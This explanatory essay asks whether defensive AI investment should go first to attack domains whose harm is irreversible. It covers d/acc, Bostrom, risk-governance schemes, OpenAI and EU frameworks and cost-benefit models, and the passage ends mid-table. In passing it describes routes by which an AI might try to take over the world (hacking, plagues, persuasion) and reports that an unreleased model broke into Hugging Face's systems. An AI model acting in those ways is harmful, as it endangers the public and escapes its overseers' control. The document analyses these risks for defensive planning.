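# Prioritizing defensive AI investment by how irreversible the harm would be

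## What does it mean to defend first where failure cannot be undone?

Prioritizing defense by irreversibility is a proposed rule for dividing protective effort among the kinds of attack that artificial intelligence (AI) makes easier or cheaper. Governments, charitable funders and AI companies have limited money, skilled staff and computing power for this work. Under the rule, they would first defend against attacks whose damage nobody could repair, which in practice usually means biological attacks.

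Suppose attackers break into a company and wipe its computers. If the company kept backups out of their reach, its staff can reinstall the machines, copy the data back and reopen, perhaps after some weeks of lost sales. Now suppose someone releases a new virus that spreads around the world and kills people. Laboratories may produce a vaccine and trade may recover, but nothing brings back the people who died. The company has suffered mostly recoverable harm, meaning damage that people can repair or compensate for within a stated time and at a bearable cost. The deaths are irreversible harm, meaning damage that no feasible effort can undo within the period that matters to the decision.

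Each case can combine recoverable and permanent harm. The attackers may have copied the company's customer files before wiping them, and no backup makes a published medical record private again. A pandemic also causes some losses that people later make up, such as lost income. The rule therefore compares the permanent loss from each attack, meaning the damage that remains after all feasible recovery.

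### The three premises

The case for the rule rests on three premises:

1. Defensive effort is scarce, so effort spent on one kind of attack is not available for another.
2. Kinds of attack differ in how far anyone can repair the harm they do.
3. Where repair is impossible, prevention is the only protection there is, and effort should go there first. Elsewhere, recovery can make up for part of what prevention misses.

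The first premise is weaker for money than for other resources. In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, guessed that many neglected protections against airborne disease would need at most $5 billion of government money. He offered the figure without a costing, but if it is roughly right, a rich government could pay for these protections without taking anything away from cyber defense. It is harder to increase the supply of experts or access to the best AI models. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Richard Moulange complained that many colleagues working directly on pandemic preparedness had yet to benefit from any special access program at the major AI companies.

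The second premise is a factual claim, and the evidence for it varies considerably by type of attack. Most of the dispute is over the third premise, which doesn't account for how likely an attack is or how much protection the next million dollars would buy. A funder could agree that a particular catastrophe would be irreversible and still decline to spend more on preventing it, because the available projects would barely change the odds.

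### What attackers damage, and at what price

An attack domain is the kind of system that an attack damages. There are five:

- Cyber: criminals encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom.
- Biological: a group releases an engineered virus.
- Financial: thieves imitate an executive's voice and persuade a bank to transfer a client's money.
- Physical: drones destroy the transformers that supply a city with electricity.
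- Political: a government lets a protest go ahead, then uses cameras and facial recognition to find the participants and arrest them quietly, as Buterin describes Russia doing.

Threats are sorted by the damage they do rather than the tool used, so AI is not a domain of its own. An AI model that helps someone design a pathogen contributes to a biological attack. A label like "cyber" can also be a poor guide to how much of the damage is permanent. If the hospital whose data was encrypted has to postpone surgery and a patient dies, a cyber attack has done irreversible harm.

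Irreversibility is easy to confuse with the offense-defense balance, which is how much attackers must spend to do harm compared with what defenders must spend to prevent it. Buterin's favorite illustration is geographical. Mountains make Switzerland expensive to invade and cheap to hold, while the open Eurasian steppe favored whoever attacked. Technology can shift the balance in the same way. If attackers and programmers both had an AI that found every flaw in a piece of code, Buterin argued in the interview, programmers would run it before publishing anything and attackers would have nothing left to find. (This works for new software. Old equipment that nobody updates keeps its flaws.)

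His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether the same logic could hold for biology. Engineers can patch a software weakness almost at once, but nobody can rewrite human bodies to close a weakness that a pathogen exploits. Wiblin also raised an objection to his own conjecture, which was that air purifiers might protect people against many diseases without changing their bodies.

Wiblin's contrast concerns how quickly defenders can close a weakness, not whether they can repair the damage already done through it. A programmer may fix a flaw within an hour, but the records that thieves took through it stay stolen. A well-guarded head of state is hard to kill, which favors the defense, but no one can reverse the killing. Harm can also be recoverable in a domain that favors attackers, so ranking domains by which side has the advantage may give a different order from ranking them by irreversibility.

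### Many narrow services

The rule would guide both spending and the development of AI systems. These systems would usually be bounded defensive services, each designed for one protective task, with limited scope, resources and authority. One might search a program for security flaws, and another might check orders for synthetic DNA against sequences from known pathogens.

The idea behind the term comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that very capable AI could arrive as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new services. Much earlier writing about advanced AI had instead imagined a single general agent with its own goals that improves itself and acts on the world at large. Olivia Lee's *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021) condensed the definition of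 a service to one that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's standard example of how an AI system can combine broad knowledge with a narrow job is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces a translation, and stops. It may translate better if it knows a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but the task gives it no reason to plan for the future or acquire resources. Drexler also separated the process of developing a service from the service itself, so that engineers can test a stable product before anyone relies on it.

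Narrow AI services appeal to defenders because a funder can buy a tool that finds security flaws or screens DNA without having to trust an AI with general authority over a network or a laboratory. Drexler also suggested that AI-based security services could safely constrain more general agents that came later, even superintelligent ones. He was writing about systems that did not yet exist, and he accepted that the same abundance of services could empower bad actors. In practice, however, many AI products now run on general-purpose language models, which can do far more than the one job a customer wants. People then have to limit the model from outside, by restricting the data it sees, the tools it can use and the decisions they leave to it.

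### From differential development to d/acc

The idea of choosing which technologies to speed up is older than these systems. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called it differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

Bostrom's argument starts from the weakness of bans. If a technology is feasible and profitable, someone will probably build it even if it is illegal. For some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals, a ban that is sometimes broken is good enough. But for a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single breach could end humanity. Governments can influence how fast technologies are developed and, to some extent, in what order. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors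 and diagnostics to come early, and biological weapons to come as late as possible. He considered a development that helped attack and defense equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country was making it.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom divided risks into endurable ones, where the victims can recover or find ways of coping, and terminal ones, which annihilate the victims or cripple them irreversibly. He also classified risks by scope, as personal, local or global. A risk that is both global and terminal is an existential risk. Bostrom ruled out trial and error for existential risks because a civilization that does not survive its first mistake cannot learn from it.

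"Failure that cannot be undone" can be read strictly, to mean only the permanent ruin of civilization, or more widely, to include mass death even if civilization carries on. A pandemic that killed twenty million people would count only on the wider reading, because humankind could endure it. The strict reading would leave out nearly every pandemic on record. Bostrom placed the great epidemics of the past, including smallpox and the Black Death, among the disasters that did not change the long-term fate of the species. The definition of irreversible harm given earlier follows the wider reading, because it is based on the period that matters to the decision, and a death lasts longer than any such period.

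In 2022, researchers at the University of Oxford restated Bostrom's principle as differential technology development. It reached a much larger public a year later, when Buterin answered a manifesto in praise of technological progress by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with what Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word essay. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) shared much of the enthusiasm of "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), an online movement for faster technological progress, but he wanted people to choose what they sped up. He named his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

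Two of those words set Buterin's view apart from Bostrom's. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously because it makes rules easier to enforce, and in an extreme case he defended a preemptive strike on a country that refused to hold back. Buterin thinks a powerful central authority is often itself the danger, so he looks for protection that doesn't require trusting the people in charge.

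*My techno-optimism* splits defense into four parts. Large-scale physical defense includes weapons against missiles, but Buterin put more weight on infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as the Starlink satellite service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Small-scale physical defense means protection against disease through air filtering, testing, monitoring wastewater for pathogens, and vaccines that local laboratories can make. Cyber defense covers attacks where all reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is, while information defense covers scams and misinformation, where people often disagree. His favorite example of information defense is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts and promotes those that readers with opposing politics find helpful.

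These four do not exactly match the five attack domains. Finance has no part of its own, so theft from a digital wallet falls under cyber defense and a scam under information defense. Political attacks fall mainly under information defense, though the fear of unaccountable power recurs throughout the essay.

In January 2025 Buterin, in *d/acc: one year later*, kept the four parts and tied them more closely to AI. He reasoned that an AI trying to take over the world might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust each other, and that each route has a matching defense. He also answered the criticism he had found most compelling, made by people who work on AI safety, that his program would suit a world with fifty years to prepare, whereas superintelligence might be about six years away. He responded by looking for ways to gain time rather than by saying which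 defenses to build first. He proposed legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

Neither essay ranks the domains by irreversibility or any other criterion. Buterin's own giving leans heavily toward biology, but he calls his entry into the field a bit of an accident. In 2021 he received a huge amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave much of it to a Covid relief group in India, expecting the group to raise at most $25 million. The group raised about $470 million, and part of that went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work against airborne disease.

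d/acc treats recovery as something to build. A 2026 explainer in Big Think described the aim as systems in which failures stay "limited, recoverable, and correctable". The irreversibility rule takes each domain's chance of recovery as given and ranks the domains by it, whereas d/acc tries to improve that chance everywhere. The two can lead to different spending priorities, since a dollar spent on backups makes cyber attacks more recoverable but does nothing for the domain at the top of the list. The economist Glen Weyl raised a more basic doubt in the same article. He does not find "defensive" a coherent category until someone specifies who needs defending, and from what. Buterin had conceded in 2023 that some technologies can be both offensive and defensive, but he thought a principle could hold even if its boundaries were unclear. Naming the attack domain answers part of Weyl's question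 by identifying the system that needs protecting, but it does not settle whether a given tool protects that system or helps someone control it.

### Who puts biology first

Moulange set out to make defensive acceleration, or d/acc, less vague. He thinks it may be the most important strategy against extreme AI risks, and he complained that its supporters had hardly gone beyond slogans. His first step is to choose a strategic area, and he chose chemical and biological defense. That makes him a clear current advocate of the biosecurity-first view, which holds that defense against biological attack should come first when effort is scarce. His choice had official support in Britain, where the government's Strategic Defence Review, as he quotes it, calls chemical and biological defense "the urgent and essential activity" among a few priorities for new research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive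 of the AI developer Anthropic, also worries more about biological risks than cyber risks.

Moulange gave three reasons for that choice: the government's priorities, his own expertise, and the speed at which AI is changing biological risk. He did not rank domains by whether people could repair the harm, so someone could accept all three reasons and still reject the irreversibility rule. The rule also may not lead to biology, since Buterin's 2023 essay describes another candidate, a government with enough AI surveillance to stay in power forever.

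## How can irreversibility be measured so that domains can be compared?

The worst attacks in every domain kill people, and death is irreversible. If one irreversible consequence were enough to rank a domain first, all five would tie. A useful ranking has to compare degrees of irreversibility for society as a whole. A society that loses a thousand people can keep its schools, courts and harvests, but a large enough loss could end them permanently.

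### Three measures

Total damage includes everything an attack costs, even what people later repair. Three measures describe how far a society can recover from it:

1. The permanent share is the permanent loss divided by the total damage. If an attack does $100 billion of damage and people eventually make good $80 billion, the permanent share is 20 percent.
2. Recovery time runs from the attack until the damaged function is back at an agreed level, for instance until 95 percent of households have electricity again.
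3. The worst plausible loss is the largest permanent loss that an attack in the domain could cause, leaving out scenarios less likely than a stated cutoff.

The share of a harm that is permanent and the size of the permanent loss can rank two harms in opposite orders. Suppose a poisoner kills one person and does no other damage, while hackers freeze card payments across a continent for ten days. If a planner values a life at $10 million (a figure chosen only for illustration), the poisoning does $10 million of damage, all of it permanent. The payment freeze costs $300 billion at first, but shoppers make most of the missing purchases later, so only $60 billion is lost for good. The permanent share is 100 percent for the poisoning and 20 percent for the freeze, but the permanent loss from the freeze is 6,000 times as large.

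The ranking therefore has to depend mainly on the size of the loss. The permanent share is more useful for choosing between prevention and recovery within a domain. A low share means repair already works, so backups and spare parts may be worth funding. Where the share is close to 100 percent, repair can recover little, so defenders have to stop the attack or limit its spread.

Recovery time matters mostly because permanent losses build up while a system is down. Suppose attackers black out a city whose hospitals have generator fuel for four days. If engineers restore the grid on the third day, perhaps nobody dies. If they need three weeks, patients who depend on ventilators and dialysis will die. A planner who has already counted those deaths as permanent losses shouldn't count them again by scoring the blackout as more severe because it lasted longer.

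The worst plausible loss is the hardest of the three to estimate, since the worst attack in a domain has usually not happened yet. The estimate also depends heavily on how likely a scenario must be to count as plausible. If biologists include scenarios with a one-in-a-million chance while cybersecurity experts include only attacks that have already occurred, biology will rank higher because its cutoff is looser. Every domain needs the same cutoff, such as one chance in a thousand over the next ten years. Likelihood affects the measure only through this cutoff, so an attack that just meets it counts as much as one that experts expect next year.

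### Pandora's box and its neighbors

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) addressed a similar problem with environmental risk in its 1998 report, *World in Transition*. The council surveyed experts, reviewed studies of how people perceive risk, and looked at the approaches of other European countries. It decided that the two standard components of a risk assessment, the extent of the damage and its probability, left out too much.

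The risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn set out the resulting scheme in *Prometheus unbound* (1999). They kept damage and probability and added six criteria:

- incertitude, meaning the doubt that a probability estimate doesn't capture
- ubiquity, or how widely the damage spreads geographically
- persistency, or how long the damage lasts
- irreversibility, meaning that nobody can restore the situation that existed before the damage
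- delay between the triggering event and the damage
- the potential to mobilize people, through fear, conflict or a sense of violated interests

Irreversibility is easy to confuse with other criteria on this list. Klinke and Renn gave replanting a forest and cleaning polluted water as examples of restoration that is possible. A felled forest may take eighty years to grow back, so the damage is persistent but reversible. The extinction of a beetle that lived on a single island is irreversible but not widespread. The three measures capture some of these distinctions: the permanent share corresponds roughly to irreversibility, recovery time to persistency, and the worst plausible loss to the extent of damage. None of them measures delay, which can make a harm much worse by hiding it until it is too late to act.

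Klinke and Renn doubted that officials working against a deadline could handle so many criteria. They proposed sorting risks into three areas, like the colors of a traffic light: normal, intermediate and intolerable. In the normal area, multiplying probability by damage is good enough. Irreversible global damage is one factor that can move a risk out of that area. They saw the goal of risk management as returning risks to the normal area, where routine measures suffice, rather than reducing them to zero.

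To decide how to treat the risks outside the normal area, the WBGU grouped them by their most extreme features and named the groups after figures from Greek mythology. The table follows Klinke and Renn (2006), *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*.

| Class | Distinctive feature | Examples | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very unlikely, but with enormous damage | Nuclear power, large chemical plants, dams | Scientific risk management |
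| Cyclops | Large and fairly well-known damage, with uncertain probability | Earthquakes, floods, infectious diseases, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Scientific risk management with some precaution |
| Pythia | Uncertain damage and uncertain probability | Sudden climate shifts, some genetic engineering in farming | Precaution |
| Pandora's box | Irreversible, persistent and widespread damage | Some human interventions in the environment | Precaution |
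| Cassandra | Likely and large damage that arrives late | Gradual climate change, loss of species | Public discussion to build awareness and trust |
| Medusa | Great public fear, though most experts expect little damage | Electromagnetic fields | Public discussion to build awareness and trust |

The Pandora's box class comes closest to the irreversibility rule. Nobody can undo its harms once they are released, so the strategy is precaution, which means acting against a serious possible harm before scientists have settled how likely or how large it is.

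The WBGU instead classed infectious diseases and biological weapons as Cyclops risks, after the one-eyed giant, because experts can see how bad they could be but not how likely they are. In Klinke and Renn's description, a Pandora risk also has effects that nobody can clearly link to specific damage while it is spreading, and people often discover the damage only after it is everywhere. A slow epidemic might fit that description, though a fast and obvious one doesn't. HIV spread for years before doctors recognized AIDS, yet Klinke and Renn list AIDS under Cyclops.

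How they classify biological weapons is weak evidence against putting biology first, because the scheme classifies each risk by its most extreme feature, and a risk can have more than one extreme feature. For example, the probability of a deadly pandemic can be uncertain and its effects irreversible. The scheme helps officials choose how to manage risks and does not rank them by irreversibility.

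One of the WBGU's exclusions is still useful for such a ranking. The WBGU left out accidents, such as car crashes, that do limited damage each time but claim many victims because the activity is so common. Those deaths are as permanent as any, but the council was looking for risks with extreme qualities, and a single crash has none at the level of a society. The worst plausible loss has a similar limit. It measures what one attack could do, so it would miss a domain in which thousands of small attacks each killed one person. To count those deaths together, a planner has to define the attack as the whole campaign.

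### A test that fast harms can pass

OpenAI wrote a version of irreversibility into its rules for releasing AI models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous capabilities that the company measures most closely and the safeguards it requires once a model has them. A capability belongs on the list only if the risk it creates passes five tests, which OpenAI based partly on a similar document from Meta:

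1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools that existed around 2021.
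5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, either people feel the severe harm at once or nobody has a workable way to head it off or repair it.

Because the last test uses "or", harms that people can repair can still pass it. Only a harm that is both slow and repairable would fail. The ten-day payment freeze would pass, since it costs hundreds of billions of dollars and everyone feels it at once, even though most of the money comes back.

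Treating speed and permanence alike makes some sense for a company deciding whether to put safeguards in place before it releases a model. The safeguards have to be there beforehand if the harm is instantaneous, because nobody has time to respond, or if it is irremediable, because a response won't help. The test is much less helpful to a funder who is choosing between better backups and better vaccines and needs to know which of the two problems each domain has.

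Three areas passed all five tests: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI called the risk from self-improving AI "potentially irremediable", but it prioritized biology over chemistry because biological threats could be more severe. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the main list to a second one, for capabilities that need more research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A domain can therefore miss the main list because it is hard to test for, even if its worst plausible loss is very large. The 2025 revision also dropped AI persuasion from the framework, for reasons the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

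The wording was still in use in September 2026, though OpenAI had by then promised to revise the framework. By mid-August, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that another, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The changes described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) affect how the company monitors, trains and isolates its models, but not the five tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, applied the existing framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive the highest rating in any area. The rating depends on what a model can do, so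 it is a poor guide to whether people could repair the damage.

### Reversibility in European rules

The European Union's AI Act makes reversibility one factor in deciding which uses of AI need strict regulation. Before the European Commission adds a use to the Act's high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to consider how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. Under the same article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights doesn't count as easily reversible.

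That presumption protects people when a company plays down an injury on the grounds that some remedy exists. But it can't rank attack domains. Hospital ransomware, an engineered virus and the mass arrest of protesters all harm health, safety or rights, so it would treat all three the same.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to a scale. Its appendix on systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, lists difficulty of reversal as a characteristic that contributes to such risks. This covers both permanent changes and those that would take extraordinary effort or time to remedy. Speed is listed separately, so unlike OpenAI's fifth test, the code doesn't treat a fast harm and a lasting one as interchangeable.

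Little of this carried over into the definition of systemic risk in OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy the European code and a Californian law and published in May 2026. The framework defines systemic risk by severity and includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm. A factory that is rebuilt within a year therefore counts the same as one that is lost forever if the financial losses are equal.

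Such thresholds also imply an exchange rate between lives and money. Fifty deaths against $1 billion works out to $20 million per death. The earlier framework set thousands of deaths or grave injuries against hundreds of billions of dollars, which is closer to $100 million per victim. OpenAI probably didn't mean either figure as a price on life. But anyone who calculates a permanent share for an attack that both kills people and destroys property needs such a price, and the result can depend on it.

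### Three invented hard cases

Suppose a dictator seizes power in a country of 40 million people, has 20,000 opponents killed, and falls after thirty years. Free elections and independent courts return, and the political system works as well as it did before. The recovery time is thirty years, so the loss of democracy is recoverable on a horizon of a century but irreversible on a horizon of ten years. For someone who was sixty when the dictator took over, it probably lasts for the rest of their life.

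The choice of horizon changes the label but not what people lost. Over thirty years, a population of that size lives through about 1.2 billion person-years, and new elections don't give anyone back the years they spent without political rights. The permanent loss therefore includes those years and the deaths, but not the institutions that were restored. The regime did enormous permanent harm even though it fell. Its worst plausible loss is larger still, because such a regime might never fall, and a planner has to ask whether that is likely enough to clear the cutoff.

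Nobody can make a file secret again once it has been copied around the internet, but the harm from the leak may still be trivial. The owner of a leaked password can change it in five minutes, and a company's leaked quarterly results would have become public within weeks anyway. But a patient can't exchange a leaked psychiatric record for a new one, and a workable recipe for a dangerous pathogen stays dangerous for as long as people are susceptible to the disease.

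So the measures must apply to the harm that follows from the leak, rather than to the loss of secrecy. For the password, recovery time is the five minutes it takes to secure the account. For the pathogen recipe, almost all of the worst plausible loss comes from what someone might later do with it. If thieves steal the recipe from a laboratory's computers and a group then uses it to start an epidemic, the deaths count as biological harm, because harm is classified by the system that an attack damages. But the break-in made those deaths possible, so a planner who looked only at the cyber column would miss the best reason to guard that laboratory.

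In the last case, a pandemic kills 10 million people and costs the world economy $15 trillion in lost output. After three years, output is back to where it would have been without the pandemic. This return stops the losses from growing but doesn't itself replace the output already lost. Suppose people make up $5 trillion through postponed purchases and extra work. The other $10 trillion, which includes restaurant meals that nobody cooked, is lost permanently.

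Its three-year recovery time makes this pandemic look far milder than the dictatorship. The share of its damage that is permanent depends on the dollar value assigned to each life. At $10 million each, the deaths add $100 trillion, and about 96 percent of the damage is permanent. At $1 million each, the share falls to 80 percent. A planner could change the pandemic's rank by permanent share just by changing that value, even though the same 10 million people would die.

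## When should irreversibility decide where the next dollar goes?

A planner who has ranked the attack domains by permanent loss knows how bad an attack in each one could be. To decide where to spend the next dollar, they also need to know how likely each attack is and how much the dollar would lower that chance.

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, combined these quantities in a study of American spending against terrorism. They calculated the benefit of a security measure by multiplying the probability of a successful attack, the losses it would cause, and the fraction by which the measure reduces the risk. Splitting the losses into a repaired part and a permanent part gives a rule for the next unit of spending:

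benefit = r × p × (T + R)

- p is the yearly chance of a successful attack.
- r is the fraction by which the next unit of spending lowers that chance.
- T is the damage that people later repair.
- R is the permanent loss.

The next unit should go wherever this product is largest. Because r describes only the next unit, it can be small in a domain where earlier spending achieved a lot.

These terms should be multiplied rather than added. Mueller and Stewart criticized the US Department of Homeland Security for often giving a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then adding up to 20 for the likelihood of one. A target that nobody would attack could outrank one that terrorists were certain to attack. They also objected to ranking risks without measuring them. A tsunami is more likely to strike New York than Columbus, Ohio, but that doesn't show that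 New York should spend much on tsunami defenses. Ranking domains by irreversibility alone has both defects because it leaves out p and r.

### An invented example

Suppose a government can spend another $100 million a year on either biological or cyber defense. The figures in this table are made up, and losses and benefits are in billions of dollars.

| | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a successful attack (p) | 0.5% | 50% |
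| Damage later repaired (T) | 2,000 | 190 |
| Permanent loss (R) | 8,000 | 10 |
| Reduction in the chance (r) | 2% | 2% |
| Yearly benefit, counting all damage | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Yearly benefit, counting permanent loss only | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The money would lower the chance of the biological attack from 0.5 to 0.49 percent, or the chance of the cyber attack from 50 to 49 percent. If we count all damage, cyber defense would prevent more expected harm (2.0 versus 1.0), because the cyber attack is a hundred times as likely, while the biological attack would do only fifty times as much damage. If we count only permanent loss, biodefense would prevent more (0.8 versus 0.1).

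Ignoring repaired damage completely is hard to justify, because repairs cost money. The engineers who spend a month rebuilding a hospital's network could have spent it on something else. If repairs cost half as much as the damage they fix, and the planner adds that cost to the permanent loss, R rises to 9,000 for biology and 105 for cyber. Cyber then scores higher than biology even on permanent loss, by 1.05 to 0.9.

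A less drastic approach counts all the damage but gives permanent loss extra weight. With the original figures, biology overtakes cyber once a dollar of permanent loss counts for about 2.4 times as much as a dollar of repaired damage. Whether any such weight is reasonable depends on values as well as arithmetic.

If biological defense were only a tenth as effective per dollar, no weight on permanent loss would be large enough to favor it. Its benefit in permanent loss prevented would fall to 0.08, against 0.1 for cyber defense. Cyber defense would then prevent more permanent loss as well as more damage overall, even though a single cyber attack does far less permanent harm. The decision therefore depends as much on how effective biological defenses are as on the permanence of the deaths.

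Irreversibility can change the decision only in the fairly narrow case where a dollar spent in one domain prevents more permanent loss, while a dollar spent in another prevents more total damage. If a dollar spent on biology prevents more of both, a planner would fund biology without a special rule for irreversibility.

### Does extra weight count the same loss twice?

The obvious objection to extra weight is double counting. R already includes everything that people can't recover, so a planner who multiplies it by 2.4 because it is permanent counts its permanence twice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that calling a loss "irreversible" settles little by itself, because time runs in one direction and every loss is irreversible in some sense. For example, someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon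 back.

Environmental economists have had a similar dispute over "option value", what people would pay to keep a choice open, such as the chance to visit a wilderness they may never see. Sunstein cites the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who thought it was just the difference between two measures of what people would pay. If so, adding it as a separate benefit could count the same thing twice.

People who favor giving irreversible harms extra weight can answer that an irreversible failure removes the chance to learn from it. A company that loses its files can keep better backups afterward, which makes the next attack less likely to succeed. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) agreed with Bostrom that existential risks allow "no second chances".

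But people can learn from an attack that kills thousands. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, airline passengers became much more alert to suspicious behavior. Mueller and Stewart credit passengers and crew, rather than expensive new security measures, with stopping a man with a bomb in his shoe in 2001 and another with a bomb in his underwear in 2009. The deaths on September 11 were irreversible, but American society survived and adapted. The argument from learning is strongest for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond, and much weaker for a pandemic that a society survives. Waiting for more evidence can also be dangerous, so Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, advised regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is to buy an "option", a precaution that lets them prevent the harm later.

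A different answer is that some losses prevent everything of value that would have come afterward. Ord counts extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and permanent dystopia among these losses.

Such losses can change the ranking without any extra weight. Suppose one in a thousand successful biological attacks in the example would kill all 8 billion people alive. At $10 million per life, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, even without counting future generations. A one-in-a-thousand chance of it adds $80 trillion to the expected permanent loss, raising R from 8,000 to about 88,000. The benefit of biological defense rises to 9.0, compared with 2.0 for cyber defense. If a similar share of cyber attacks could end humanity, however, the planner would have to add that loss to the cyber column too.

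Bostrom went further and proposed that people acting for the good of everyone should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) responds with a hypothetical case in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but its lasting control over citizens would make the future 5 percent less valuable. If a future without either problem is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet anyone following Bostrom's principle would choose the government.

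The 5 percent loss in this example is also permanent, so a planner who gives special weight to extinction alone could fund biological safety while allowing a larger irreversible political loss. Bostrom had acknowledged that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to expect many futures in between, including ones in which different groups share the world's resources and use them well or badly.

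The other reason people give for extra weight is that nobody knows the probabilities well. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) based the case for precautions against worst cases partly on the distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. Suppose experts think the yearly chance of the biological attack is equally likely to be 0.05, 0.5 or 5 percent. The middle estimate is still 0.5 percent, but the average is 1.85 percent. Using the average raises the benefit of biological defense from 1.0 to 3.7, which is more than the benefit of cyber defense.

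Uncertainty about p doesn't always favor biology. r may be just as uncertain, because defenders rarely get to test a protection against the attack they fear most. Mueller and Stewart also quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who warned that people can use worst-case thinking to support opposite policies. They can oppose a nuclear plant because it might melt down, or support it because a power shortage might cause society to collapse. A planner who imagines the worst possible virus should also imagine the worst possible attack on the electricity grid.

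Limited knowledge can still support a rough estimate of probability. Mueller and Stewart inferred the chance of a terrorist attack from the price of terrorism insurance. In 2009 the median premium for a property worth $303 million was $9,541 a year, which implied a chance of attack below one in 30,000. The true chance may have been higher, since the federal government had promised insurers some help with terrorism losses. Insurers could also draw on decades of records of terrorist attacks, and no such records exist for engineered pandemics.

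The double-counting objection still holds after these replies, although they show how easily a planner can underestimate the loss. Lost learning and lost future value belong in R, and uncertainty belongs in the estimates of p and r. Once a planner has included them, multiplying R again needs further justification. Sunstein describes another sense of irreversibility, in which a loss is qualitatively unlike any other, such as the extinction of a species. But he doesn't think this sense implies any particular level of spending.

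The size of a loss can justify extra weight even if its permanence can't. People who lose 40 percent of their income usually suffer more than twice as much as people who lose 20 percent, because they have to give up things that matter more to them. Preventing one large loss can therefore be worth more than preventing many small ones that add up to the same amount.

### Large catastrophes change one another's value

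In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) built this aversion to large losses into an economic model of a society facing several kinds of disaster. Disasters of each kind arrive at random, at a known average rate, and each one permanently lowers consumption (the goods and services people use) by some fraction. Every disaster in the model is therefore irreversible, and the question is which kinds society should pay to eliminate.

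In their simplest example, two disasters will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption today and 35 percent at the later date. People would give up 40 percent to prevent one disaster if the other still happened, so each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet society does best by preventing only one, because paying the first 35 percent makes people poorer and a second sacrifice hurts them more. They would give up 60 percent to prevent both disasters, not the 80 percent you would get by adding the two figures.

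The result depends on a number called η (eta), which measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer. At η = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. Martin and Pindyck convert the benefit and cost of preventing each disaster into units of well-being. When η = 2, the formulas are:

B = 1 ÷ (1 − w) − 1

K = 1 ÷ (1 − τ) − 1

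The largest share of consumption that people would give up to eliminate a disaster is w, and the share they would have to give up is τ (tau). (For other values of η above 1, the fraction in each formula is raised to the power η − 1.) Martin and Pindyck's summary is that benefits add but costs multiply. Society should prevent the set of disasters for which 1 plus the sum of the benefits, B, divided by the product of the (1 + K) terms, is highest.

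Because of the multiplication, starting with the worst disaster can be a mistake. In another of their examples, preventing disaster X costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, while preventing either Y or Z costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. These fractions convert to a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5 for X, and a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25 for each of Y and Z.

| Disasters prevented | Calculation | Score |
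|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| X | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Y or Z alone | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
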